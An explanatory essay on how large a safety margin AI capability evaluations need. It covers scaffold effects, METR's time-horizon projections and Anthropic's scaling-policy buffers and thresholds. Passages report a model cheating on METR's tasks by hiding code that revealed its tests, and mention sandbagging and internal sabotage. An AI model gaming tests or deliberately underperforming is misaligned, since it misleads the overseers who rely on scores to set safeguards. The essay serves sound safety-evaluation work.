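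*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the ceiling by using models that solved far fewer tasks. On 300 tasks from the original SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. With Qwen3.7-Max, OpenCode led by 2.67 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained these models specifically on this kind of bug fixing because it gets so much attention in the industry. If so, the training has replaced the scaffold, as the case for a small margin requires.

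The same two models gained more on ProgramBench, where an agent has to build a whole program, often tens of thousands of lines long, from scratch.

| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max, ProgramBench score | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ProgramBench score |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.88 | 45.14 |
| OpenCode | 51.68 | 52.48 |
| Claude Code | 52.33 | 52.76 |

A margin of 3 points would have covered the move from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode for both models on bug fixing, but ProgramBench would have required a margin of 7 to 9. *SWE Atlas* (2026) similarly found that, on coding tasks that require a lot of exploration first, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did notably better in Codex and Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent. They also searched and ran code about 1.5 to 2 times as much.

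A more elaborate scaffold can also lower an agent's score. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) tested agents on tasks from across the research process, which are closer to the automated-research threshold than bug fixing is. With Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code succeeded on 62.2% and another elaborate scaffold, Hermes Agent, on 64.6%, while the simpler mini-SWE-agent did better than both. An assessor can't assume that the most sophisticated product gives the highest score, and trying a simple scaffold as well takes little extra work.

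Two scaffolds with similar totals may also solve different tasks. *ReCreate* (2026) ran one model in five scaffolds. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, but 184 were solved by at least one of the five, and only 52 by all five. *ReCreate* treats the 37 issues that the best scaffold missed as gains that a better scaffold could recover. Some of them probably are, but repeated attempts in one scaffold also raise the total, and to solve all 184, a single agent would have to know which approach to use on each issue.

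### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

All of these comparisons use scaffolds that existed at the same time, but a safety margin has to allow for later ones. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested how the score changes as a scaffold develops. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code CLI, a coding agent from Alibaba, with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran each task twice per release, for 3,500 runs in total.

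The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with a mean of 30.5%. It showed no significant upward trend across releases (the rank correlation between release order and score was 0.208, p = 0.231), and one of the earliest releases already scored 39%. Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 for the first nine releases to about 668,000 for the latest.

Some releases were probably better than others, even though the later ones weren't better on the whole. The two runs of a task agreed 87.7% of the time, which implies that chance typically moves a release's average by about 2.5 points. If the releases had all been equally good, their scores would probably have spread over about 10 points, but they spread over 16.

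The best score matters more than the trend when setting a safety margin. An assessor who happened to test the early release that scored 39% would have needed almost no margin for later releases. One who tested the release that scored 23% would have needed a margin of 16 points, but could have avoided most of it by testing several releases.

The study is weak evidence of how much a determined team could add. Much of the work on Qwen Code was unrelated to solving more tasks; one of the larger changes let the product work in other languages. By contrast, automated searches such as Meta-Harness, which keep only the changes that raise the score, found gains. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also stopped every run after ten minutes. Later releases took 18% more turns, so the time limit may have cut off more of their runs and hidden an improvement. The model is also fairly small, using only 3 billion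 of its 80 billion weights for each token, and a stronger model might have made better use of the new features.

### How repairing failures builds in part of the margin

An assessor can also shrink the margin by crediting the model in advance for tasks it failed for easily fixable reasons. Under METR's elicitation guidelines, the assessor repairs spurious failures or counts them as successes, but treats real failures and tradeoffs differently.

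A failure counts as spurious only if one simple fix would remove it on almost any task. An attentive person with no special expertise should be able to spot it, and it should recur in the same direction. Examples include waiting for a human to approve the next step and submitting an unchecked answer with most of the budget left. In its comparison of coding products, METR repaired failures of this kind by rescoring correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of stray spaces and line breaks.

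Real failures, such as forgetting the goal, have no obvious fix and still count against the model if work on the practice tasks doesn't correct them.

Some failures involve a tradeoff, where an easy fix would help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on long tasks, but telling it to check less would cause mistakes on other tasks. The assessor can count these failures as spurious, or look for a reasonable fix on the practice tasks and accept the failures that remain on the test.

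Suppose an agent makes 100 test runs and succeeds in 30. The assessor reads the other 70 and sorts them as follows.

| Result of the run | Runs | Treatment | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 30 | Counted | 30% |
| Answer submitted unchecked, with tokens to spare | 10 | Spurious: counted as successes | 40% |
| Tokens used up on checking every step | 15 | Tradeoff: a fix from the practice tasks rescues 6 | 46% |
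| Agent lost track of the goal or reasoned badly | 45 | Real: left as failures | 46% |

The adjusted score of 46% already includes 16 points of allowance before the assessor adds any margin. Counting all 15 tradeoffs as successes would give 55%. Rerunning the 10 spurious failures would usually give a lower score than counting them as successes, because some would fail again for other reasons.

Suppose the threshold is 60% and the margin is 10 points, ignoring the confidence interval. Adding the margin to the raw score gives 40%, and the model passes easily. Adding it to the adjusted score gives 56%, and the model only just passes. If the tradeoffs all count as successes, the result is 65%, and the assessor must treat the model as above the threshold. A 10-point margin therefore means little unless the assessor also explains how the score was calculated. A large margin on top of an adjusted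 score may count the same easy fixes twice.

METR's procedure depends on the assessor sorting failures honestly, since an assessor who wants a low score can call every failure real. METR suggests that a third party read the transcripts and check that each remaining failure has an explanation and is sorted correctly.

Even if the procedure works, it mainly covers the elicitation gap. METR asks assessors to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. That declaration doesn't rule out another team trying a hundred strategies and finding one within a week that raises the score a lot, so the margin still has to cover such discoveries.

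### The dispute over unused ability

Researchers use the term "overhang" for ability that a model has but that nobody has yet drawn out. They disagree about how much of it there is.

People who think the overhang is large point to GPT-3, which came out before anyone knew most of what users would later get it to do. Companies now race to train the next model and spend much less effort exploring the last one. If a lot of ability stays hidden this way, a model could pass its safety test while already well past the threshold. Assessors may also underestimate the problem because people naturally treat an unknown quantity as zero.

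Sceptics ask for an example of a useful task that current models fail but could do with better prompts or scaffolds, without an enormous budget. In their experience, models fail at hard bugs or unfamiliar code because they reason badly, which a scaffold can only partly fix. Many of the tricks that do work are specific to one task, and the person who invents the trick is doing part of the job. This matters for automated research because a system that needs a new handmade prompt for every experiment has automated little of the work.

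The reply is that nobody should expect to name the example today. People know far more about using language models than they did three years ago, and in another three years they will know more about using today's models. We can therefore infer little about future scaffolds from today's. To rule out a large overhang, assessors would have to be better at elicitation than the engineers who will work on the model years later.

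This objection applies to METR's tests of GPT-4 and of the coding products, because both used only methods that existed at the time, but it doesn't show that future gains will be large. Researchers could test this by applying the best current methods to the best models of six, twelve or eighteen months ago and checking whether those models then match today's. Sceptics expect that they would fall short. METR's long work on its scaffolds also gained less than waiting about six months for developers to improve their post-training, which sceptics take as some evidence that even the best scaffold in three years' time wouldn't make a drastic difference. Critics answer that METR doesn't specialise in building coding agents, so its modest gains are weak evidence of what specialists could do. METR's later test of Claude Code and Codex weakens that answer for the specialists of early 2026, but provides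 no evidence about later ones.

A newer argument for a small margin is based on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Developers now use it heavily to teach models to complete tasks with tools, which should draw out most of the ability that is easy to reach, at least on similar tasks and with similar budgets. The gap between measured and achievable performance may still be large on messier work, where success is hard to check. An assessor could set a rough upper limit for such work by assuming that the model would do as well as it does on the tasks it trained on. Bigger budgets could still produce gains that would otherwise take six to twelve months of progress, but at a much higher cost. Critics reply that nobody has shown this cost to be a firm limit. They also worry that elicitation may gradually stop working as models become more advanced, without any obvious sign.

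Reinforcement learning also provides the best evidence against the sceptics. Developers used it to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models showed that earlier post-training had left a lot of ability unused, and some people who doubt that scaffolds matter much accept this. Further training of the same pretrained model counts as a post-release gain, so evidence that scaffolds add little can justify a small margin only against people who can't do that training. The developer's own staff can do it, as can anyone with the weights and enough compute.

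## The case against any fixed margin

Advocates of large and small margins both assume that an assessor can estimate on release day how much a model's capabilities will later improve. Some researchers doubt this, because nobody knows then who will work on the model, for how long or with which methods. They conclude that no number added to the model's score can give an upper bound on its later performance, and would rely on repeated tests and forecasts instead.

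When an agent completes a task, it shows that the model can do it, but a failed run shows only that the model fails with the prompts, tools and budget used, and nobody can try all the alternatives. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations of AI, applies this to published results, arguing that a claim about a model's capabilities that does not specify how they were elicited is a claim about a testing configuration. To infer an upper bound on capability from failed runs, the assessor must also assume that nobody will later get better results from the same model.

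### The bounding adversary

Redwood Research turns that assumption into a checkable condition. The assessor can't test a model against everyone who might later use or modify it, so a test team stands in for them. The essay calls this team a bounding adversary if it is at least as dangerous as the people it stands in for. To check this, the assessor compares the labour and skill of the two groups. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for instance, is probably larger and more skilled than the likely pool of lone terrorists. If the contractors can't get a model to do something dangerous, the terrorists probably can't either.

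The contractors can't match everyone who works on open-source AI. Redwood Research argues that this doesn't matter much at any one moment, because the contractors can use a newly published scaffold as easily as the terrorists can. It matters a great deal over time, because if methods improve radically after a developer publishes a model's weights, the test team would have to stand in for everyone who improves those methods. A developer probably can't produce a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community".

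The comparison is even less favourable for automated research, where the test team would have to match the developer's own engineers. An outside assessor can't do that. The developer's internal test team may have the same skills, but it is only a small part of the company.

In a chapter on misuse, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses how much effort an assessor should put into raising a model's score. The aim is to find the score the model could reach with about as much further work as a motivated bad actor would put in. But there is always another way to improve the score, so the work has "no clear boundary". The paper considers a cautious rule, under which the assessor puts in more effort, adjusted for quality, than the bad actor would. It calls this rule probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, and leaves the right amount as an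 open question.

Better access can make up for some of the difference in numbers. An assessor who can fine-tune the model, or who gets a version without refusal training, has an advantage over most later users. But outside assessors rarely get much of this access, and it gives them no advantage over the developer's staff, who have even more.

Extra effort can also fail for technical reasons. Fine-tuning a model on human demonstrations may hold it back if its best strategy isn't a human one. Redwood Research points out that agents on RE-Bench checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts. Reinforcement learning could find such strategies, but it needs a grader who can tell good work from bad. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately do worse than it can. According to the essay, models of the time couldn't do this selectively on the tasks that mattered, so sandbagging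 casts more doubt on future tests than on past ones.

### Short tests and unknown methods

METR ran into these limits in September 2024, when it evaluated o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. On METR's autonomy and AI research tasks, neither did better than the best public model it had already tested. METR still said it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. A few days of work on the agent had substantially improved o1-preview's performance, and a few more days might well have improved it further.

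METR's evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, published in January 2025, used an earlier checkpoint of o1 (a copy saved before training finished), not the released version or the more expensive o1-pro. The joint report by the American and British AI safety institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), also covers "a version of" o1. Even a sound upper bound on an early checkpoint's capabilities might not hold for the finished model.

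Many of the failures also looked fixable. One commentator on the o1 results argued that if 70% of the failures were spurious, removing even some of them would greatly improve performance. A METR researcher replied that METR uses "spurious" broadly, and that in experiments with earlier models a little work had fixed about half of the problems it called spurious. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 runs. On these figures, 42 of the failures are spurious and a little work would fix 21 of them. If those 21 runs then succeeded, the score would rise from 40% to 61%, and another 21 spurious failures would remain.

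The same researcher agreed that o1's capabilities were hard to bound, but had seen no groundbreaking advance from better scaffolds. Scaffolds such as AIDE had produced "substantial" gains in o1-preview's coding after its release, and the researcher expected similar gains for o1 within months. So METR declined to state a bound because it had no good way to say how large later gains could get, not because it believed they would be enormous.

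Testing periods have stayed short. METR had two weeks in November 2025 to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received checkpoints on 4 and 7 November, then learned on 12 November that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a draft two days later and published on 19 November, which left about a week for most of the results in the report. By comparison, METR had spent four engineer-weeks on its KernelAgent scaffold for a single benchmark. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the pace of development and the rapidly rising cost of compute are putting pressure on evaluators just as capabilities become harder to measure.

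More time would help with known methods, but no sample can include a method that nobody has invented. Past gains are a guide to future ones only if the new methods resemble the old, which they sometimes don't. Epoch AI looked for changes in the pace of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures. The data best fitted separate trends for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models making a one-off jump in performance and then improving about two to three times as fast as the others.

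Epoch AI compared different models, so its figures don't measure post-release gains. But much of reasoning models' advantage comes from further training, and an assessor who had based a margin on 2023 prompts and scaffolds would have had no reason to allow for gains from further training.

Supporters of fixed margins could suggest doubling the largest gain on record. That might well be enough, but the doubling is a guess about methods that no data cover. A margin large enough for every conceivable surprise would also put nearly every strong model above the threshold, so the developer could no longer use the test to identify which ones need stronger safeguards.

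### Retesting and forecasting

Redwood Research suggests two replacements for a permanent bound: monitoring capabilities and forecasting their improvement. To monitor capabilities, the developer tests the model against the people and methods available at the time, then retests it when better scaffolds or training methods appear. The test team then has to represent only the researchers who could improve the model before the next test, rather than all future researchers. If the score gets close to the threshold, the developer can restrict the model or strengthen its safeguards. Some company policies already require retests.

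This only works if the developer retests its old models too, because a better scaffold may raise the scores of several that are still in use. Each retest also needs a fresh attempt at elicitation, because running the old agent again would mostly reproduce the old score. The number of models and methods to cover grows over time, and so does the cost of testing. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that stronger elicitation often takes more resources, which makes informative tests slower and much more expensive.

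According to the same paper, elicitation should bring out performance close to the model's ceiling. If it doesn't, the assessor should know how to extrapolate from the measured score to the ceiling, for instance from the history of improvements in elicitation. This extrapolation is a forecast, and it needs the kind of data on past gains that supporters of a margin also use.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives a different reason for forecasting. A test just before release comes too late if employees are already using the model or someone has already stolen it. METR therefore wants developers to forecast the capabilities of future models and avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle. At a minimum, it wants them to test a model before its use spreads within the company. METR still considers tests before release likely to be necessary, but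 not sufficient.

### METR's six-month projection

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the clearest example of using a forecast instead of a fixed margin. METR asked whether OpenAI's models could, within six months, speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or cause a similarly rapid acceleration. It also considered whether they could survive and spread without human help. Because the assessment covered a period of OpenAI's development, METR had to consider the company's next models as well as the one it had tested.

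In its previous report, on GPT-5, METR instead set the margin in units of capability. It judged the risk from further "incremental" development, defined as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. METR came to see this definition as circular, because it limits future capabilities by assuming they won't grow by more than a certain amount. METR now prefers to define these forecasts by inputs such as calendar time or growth in compute.

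GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 to 350 minutes. METR used a bootstrap to generate many plausible pairs of a starting horizon and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. It projected each pair forward, but started the clock 60 days early, in case OpenAI had been using equally capable models internally before the release. For each future date, it then took the 97.5th percentile of the results. In its simplest form, each projection is

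h(t) = h₀ × 2^((t + s)/d)

where *h₀* is the measured horizon, *t* the time ahead, *s* the developer's head start and *d* the time in which horizons double. With a head start of two months and a doubling time of four months, the horizon after six months is four times as long, or 10 hours 48 minutes. With a doubling time of seven months, it is about 6 hours. METR's high percentile gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and considered even 20 hours too short for the dangers it was assessing.

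METR called this extrapolation aggressive, but it left little room above the recent trend. In a January 2026 post for METR, one of the main researchers behind the time horizon work wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months (METR, 2026), or doubled about every three and a half months. With that doubling time and the same head start, the formula gives about 13 hours after six months, almost the same as METR's worst case. The match may be partly luck, because the sixfold figure covers the whole industry and METR's projection covers only OpenAI.

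The projection also depends on the starting score, and therefore on elicitation. In OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, the model's horizon was less than an hour, though METR couldn't run it on exactly the same tasks. An assessor with only that scaffold would have started from less than half of METR's figure. Removing seven faulty tasks and counting runs in which the model cheated as successes would nearly double METR's figure, to about 5 hours 15 minutes. If the worst case grew in proportion, it would be about 26 hours. METR had good reason to count cheating as failure, and thought that even 5 hours 15 minutes was far from concerning.

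METR tried to reduce this uncertainty by asking OpenAI for assurances. OpenAI stated that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, but METR did not verify this independently. If the statement was true, it addressed methods that OpenAI had and METR lacked, which outside testing could not have revealed. It did not cover methods that OpenAI would invent later.

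The projection is also least reliable when new methods appear. METR could not rule out a break in the trend from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute, and its 20-hour bound assumes that neither happens. The projection therefore covers ordinary progress, including steadily improving scaffolds, but not the surprises that critics of fixed margins worry about most. METR had also been making such projections for only about eight months. It hopes to work with developers to estimate how likely breaks in the trend are and to notice them early.

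### What METR kept in 2026

The six-month projection depended on a test that could measure the best models, but measuring them soon became difficult. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for its time horizon. That interval is too wide for an assessor who needs to show that a model's horizon is below 20 hours.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended mostly on how METR counted the model's cheating. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it had to pass.

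| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not stated |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement and published no six-month projection. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR still used the trend to check whether a model was roughly where people would expect, but it no longer had a starting point precise enough to calculate a bound from.

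METR's review, published a month earlier, relied on evidence from after release. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found the argument inadequate. It rested partly on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests, and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field, had since supported it.

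Waiting for months of use can provide better evidence than a rushed test, but Anthropic could not have used that evidence to decide whether to release the model. If it had counted against release, the model would already have been in use.

METR has also moved further towards assessing companies over a period. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) planned regular assessments of each developer as a whole, using evidence from real-world use, capability tests, extrapolation and information from the company. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two such exercises, for February to March and August to October 2026. Part of the proposed assessment is an estimate of how much AI automation is speeding up capability growth inside the company. This estimate is closer to the automated-research threshold than a benchmark score is, and it would include the effect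 of a new scaffold regardless of who invented it. But it measures a speed-up that has already begun. METR also continues to evaluate single models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

### Why a margin is still needed

Retesting helps only someone who can act on the result. Redwood Research accepts this, and recommends monitoring only while the model remains secure on the developer's servers. Once the weights are public or stolen, a bad result comes too late. METR points out that even if a developer withdraws a model from public or internal use, somebody may steal the weights as long as they are stored without strong security. A developer therefore needs a bound on later capability gains before it releases weights, but this is also the case in which a bound is hardest to justify.

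Supporters of margins also reply that a forecast is a margin expressed in time. METR's worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes was five times the measured horizon, and its 20-hour bound was more than seven times the measured horizon. An assessor who multiplied the measured horizon by seven and compared the result with the threshold would have reached the same conclusion. The forecast does improve on a margin that stays the same for every model and every year, because it adds an expiry date and a stated rate of growth that other people can check and the assessor can revise.

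Even developers who retest often need to allow for the gain between tests and the time it takes to respond. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the current practice of setting a buffer, in effective compute or in months, so that developers have time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. Suppose better scaffolds add two points a month to a model's score, the developer retests every three months, and new safeguards take two months to put in place. A model just below the trigger at one test could gain ten points before the safeguards are ready, so the trigger has to be at least ten points below the threshold.

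*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, also treats conservative thresholds as a way to compensate for imperfect elicitation. None of this proves that a given margin is large enough. But a developer that refuses to specify a margin still has to decide whether to release its model, and if it releases one that scores 46% against a threshold of 60%, it has accepted a margin of 14 points.

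## The margins that developers and regulators have adopted

Of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, only Anthropic has published a number for its safety margin, and it withdrew that number after about a year. All three have at some point set fixed intervals for retesting but have since loosened most of those rules. In Europe, a code of practice now calls for a margin but lets developers choose its size.

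### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards at each higher AI Safety Level. Its models were then at level 2. Level 3 required better protection against theft and misuse, and Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to reach level 3 before that protection was ready.

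A developer that tests only at intervals may train a model past the danger level between two tests. Anthropic therefore aimed to have its tests trigger early, with a sixfold buffer in effective compute before the danger level. It planned to retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 6 units of effective compute, so the test triggers at 1. A model tested just below 1 passes, and training continues to just below 4 before the next test. That test triggers, and effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before it reaches the danger level. Anthropic wanted this remaining margin so that training could safely continue while the tests ran.

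The remainder leaves little room for a better scaffold. Most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. The buffer could absorb a fivefold gain on a model that had finished training, but if the same gain multiplied a fourfold increase in compute, the total would be a factor of 20. The three-month tests were supposed to catch such gains. The compute rule would have missed some of them, because Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute through measures such as how well the model predicts text, which a new scaffold doesn't change.

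Anthropic's definition of level 3 also allowed for some elicitation. A model qualified if it already had the dangerous ability, or could gain it through further post-training that cost less than 1% of the original training. This covered fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and prompts, but only the best techniques known to Anthropic at the time. The rule dealt with the elicitation gap, while the buffer was meant to cover techniques invented later. Anthropic accepted that nobody could set a true upper bound on a model's capabilities. It also saw a small risk that a stolen level 3 model could become able to survive and spread by itself after later improvements, because the size of those improvements was hard to estimate.

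Under the policy, if a model triggered a test and the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and assess how dangerous the model was. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one. If the model was close to the danger level, Anthropic would resume training only once the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

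Under another rule, if a released model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to withdraw a model altogether, because the buffer should have kept the model below the danger level.

Anthropic never applied the sixfold buffer to a threshold for automated research. In 2023 it mentioned autonomous AI research only as an early guess at what level 4 might involve. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, in the same update that removed the buffer.

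### Why Anthropic withdrew the number

Before that update, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own policy and found that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It lacked techniques for predicting a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

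The review also found that some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic believed the risk of a serious underestimate was low. But these techniques were well known in 2024, and repeated attempts alone had doubled o1-preview's medal rate on MLE-bench. If a test leaves them out, gains from existing techniques use up part of the buffer, leaving less for new ones.

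The new policy still required a retest whenever effective compute grew fourfold, but it extended the time-based interval from three months to six. According to Anthropic, quarterly testing had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. One round had finished three days late because staff were still improving their elicitation. A longer interval should make each measured score more accurate, but it also gives people twice as long to improve the model between tests. Anthropic had just stopped stating a safety margin, but any margin meant to last until the next test would have to be correspondingly larger.

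Anthropic said it would replace the buffer and the 1% rule by matching the effort it expected from potential adversaries and informally estimating how further scaling and research would affect the results. It said the science of evaluation was not mature enough for "confident predictions about the precise buffer". Opponents of fixed margins make much the same objection, and Anthropic's experience supports it, because the company had a numerical buffer for a year and could not show that its tests met it.

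Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, required a full assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last model fully assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. In the assessment, it had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it couldn't, it would treat the model as above the threshold.

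Anthropic's policy included some "headroom" in case a customer fine-tuned the model or a thief improved it in the months after testing. Anthropic gave no figure for the headroom and said the effects of such changes were very difficult to estimate. If a model tested just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold growth in effective compute until the level 3 safeguards were in place.

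For automated research, this headroom should have allowed for improvements by Anthropic's own engineers rather than by outsiders. Anthropic defined widely accessible enhancements as those that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure, but its engineers have both. Anthropic noted in May 2025 that the danger at its first AI research threshold came from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company and generally did not depend on stolen weights. To assess that danger, an assessor needs to know what the developer's best internal scaffold will be able to do in six months, and the policy required no such estimate beyond the informal forecasts.

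### A lower test that ran out

The 2025 policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model would cross the first, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It would cross the second, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute.

At first, Anthropic did not have to test for either threshold directly. It could rule out both by showing that a model had not reached an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Such a checkpoint is a margin set as a lower test score, because a model that fails it would have to improve enough to pass it and then improve further to reach the real threshold. The policy did not say how far the checkpoint was from the thresholds.

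By February 2026, that margin was gone. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could simply rule out AI R&D-4. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, relying mainly on impressions of its work on long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey's most important question as whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in scaffolding and tools. According to Anthropic, none of the 16 respondents thought it could.

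METR doubted that the answers supported much of a conclusion. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%. Five of the 16 employees had originally chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four then gave the lowest answer, and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Nobody followed up in the same way with the employees whose first answers implied a low risk.

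The wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide on the stricter safety level, and the table with the main question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either an option for a chance below 1% or a free choice of percentage. It was especially sceptical that people could judge the limits of elicitation for a model they had not used much.

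A critic had raised a similar objection to Anthropic's survey for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. The critic pointed out that the model passed if most respondents thought it could not do a junior researcher's job and most said it sped up their work less than threefold, so it could have passed even if a quarter of them thought it could do the job.

Even with better wording, the question would have covered only some of the gains that matter. It allowed for three months of work, while the policy let Anthropic wait up to six months before the next full assessment, unless compute grew fourfold first. It also specified modest improvements, but Anthropic reported that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tools. In one of the company's tests, which involved writing kernels, the model performed more than twice as well with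 an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. This shows that Anthropic's usual set-up had missed a large gain that its own staff could already get, although a single kernel test can't show that a model could do a researcher's whole job.

Anthropic took other precautions with Opus 4.6. It tested several versions of the model from different stages of training, including some without safety training, and used the highest score any of them reached. It also put in place the two safeguards that AI R&D-4 would have required. The model was already protected at the required level of security, and Anthropic wrote a sabotage risk report meant to meet the standard for models above the threshold. It had promised to write such a report for every later model that exceeded Opus 4.5, so that safety would not depend on a subjective judgement about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

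If a developer applies the safeguards early, treating a model as though it were already above the threshold, the size of the margin matters less because underestimating later gains does little harm. This works when the next set of safeguards is manageable, such as a risk report. It would be much harder at AI R&D-5, where the policy required security against state-backed thieves.

### What version 3 keeps

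Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The July 2026 version contains no numerical buffer and no longer requires a retest after a fourfold growth in compute. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds.

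These rules give Anthropic regular occasions to reassess old models, because each new report must include test results for every model it covers. But the policy does not require Anthropic to redo elicitation each time, so it could repeat an old score that a better scaffold would now beat. The policy also does not specify how far below the threshold a model must be. Anthropic writes that it can't yet describe in detail the tests that will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

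Anthropic has also changed the threshold itself. A model now meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The alternative condition is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which means that Anthropic observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress and it is plausible that the automation of research is largely responsible.

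In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers normally use three times as much compute each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years of progress would fit into one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold. The baseline is the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. In July 2026 the company added that the condition would not be met if AI tools only kept overall progress constant by offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

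Replacing the entire research staff is a far higher bar than replacing one junior researcher. A model that was uncomfortably close to AI R&D-4 in early February was therefore much further from the new threshold at the end of the month, without any change to the model. This leaves Anthropic more room for later gains, but it also lets a model do more before the strongest measures apply. The new policy partly offsets this with a separate, lower threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage.

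The acceleration condition and METR's proposed estimate of how much AI is speeding up a company's progress would both detect the effect of any new scaffold, but possibly only after the speed-up had begun. Anthropic can act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one, but it would then need the kind of forecast it found too uncertain in 2024.

Reaching the threshold no longer means an automatic pause. Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development inside the company, run ambitious security projects and publish Risk Reports with outside review. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone. It commits to delaying its work if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if all the competitors that have one can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. It remains free to pause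 in other circumstances.

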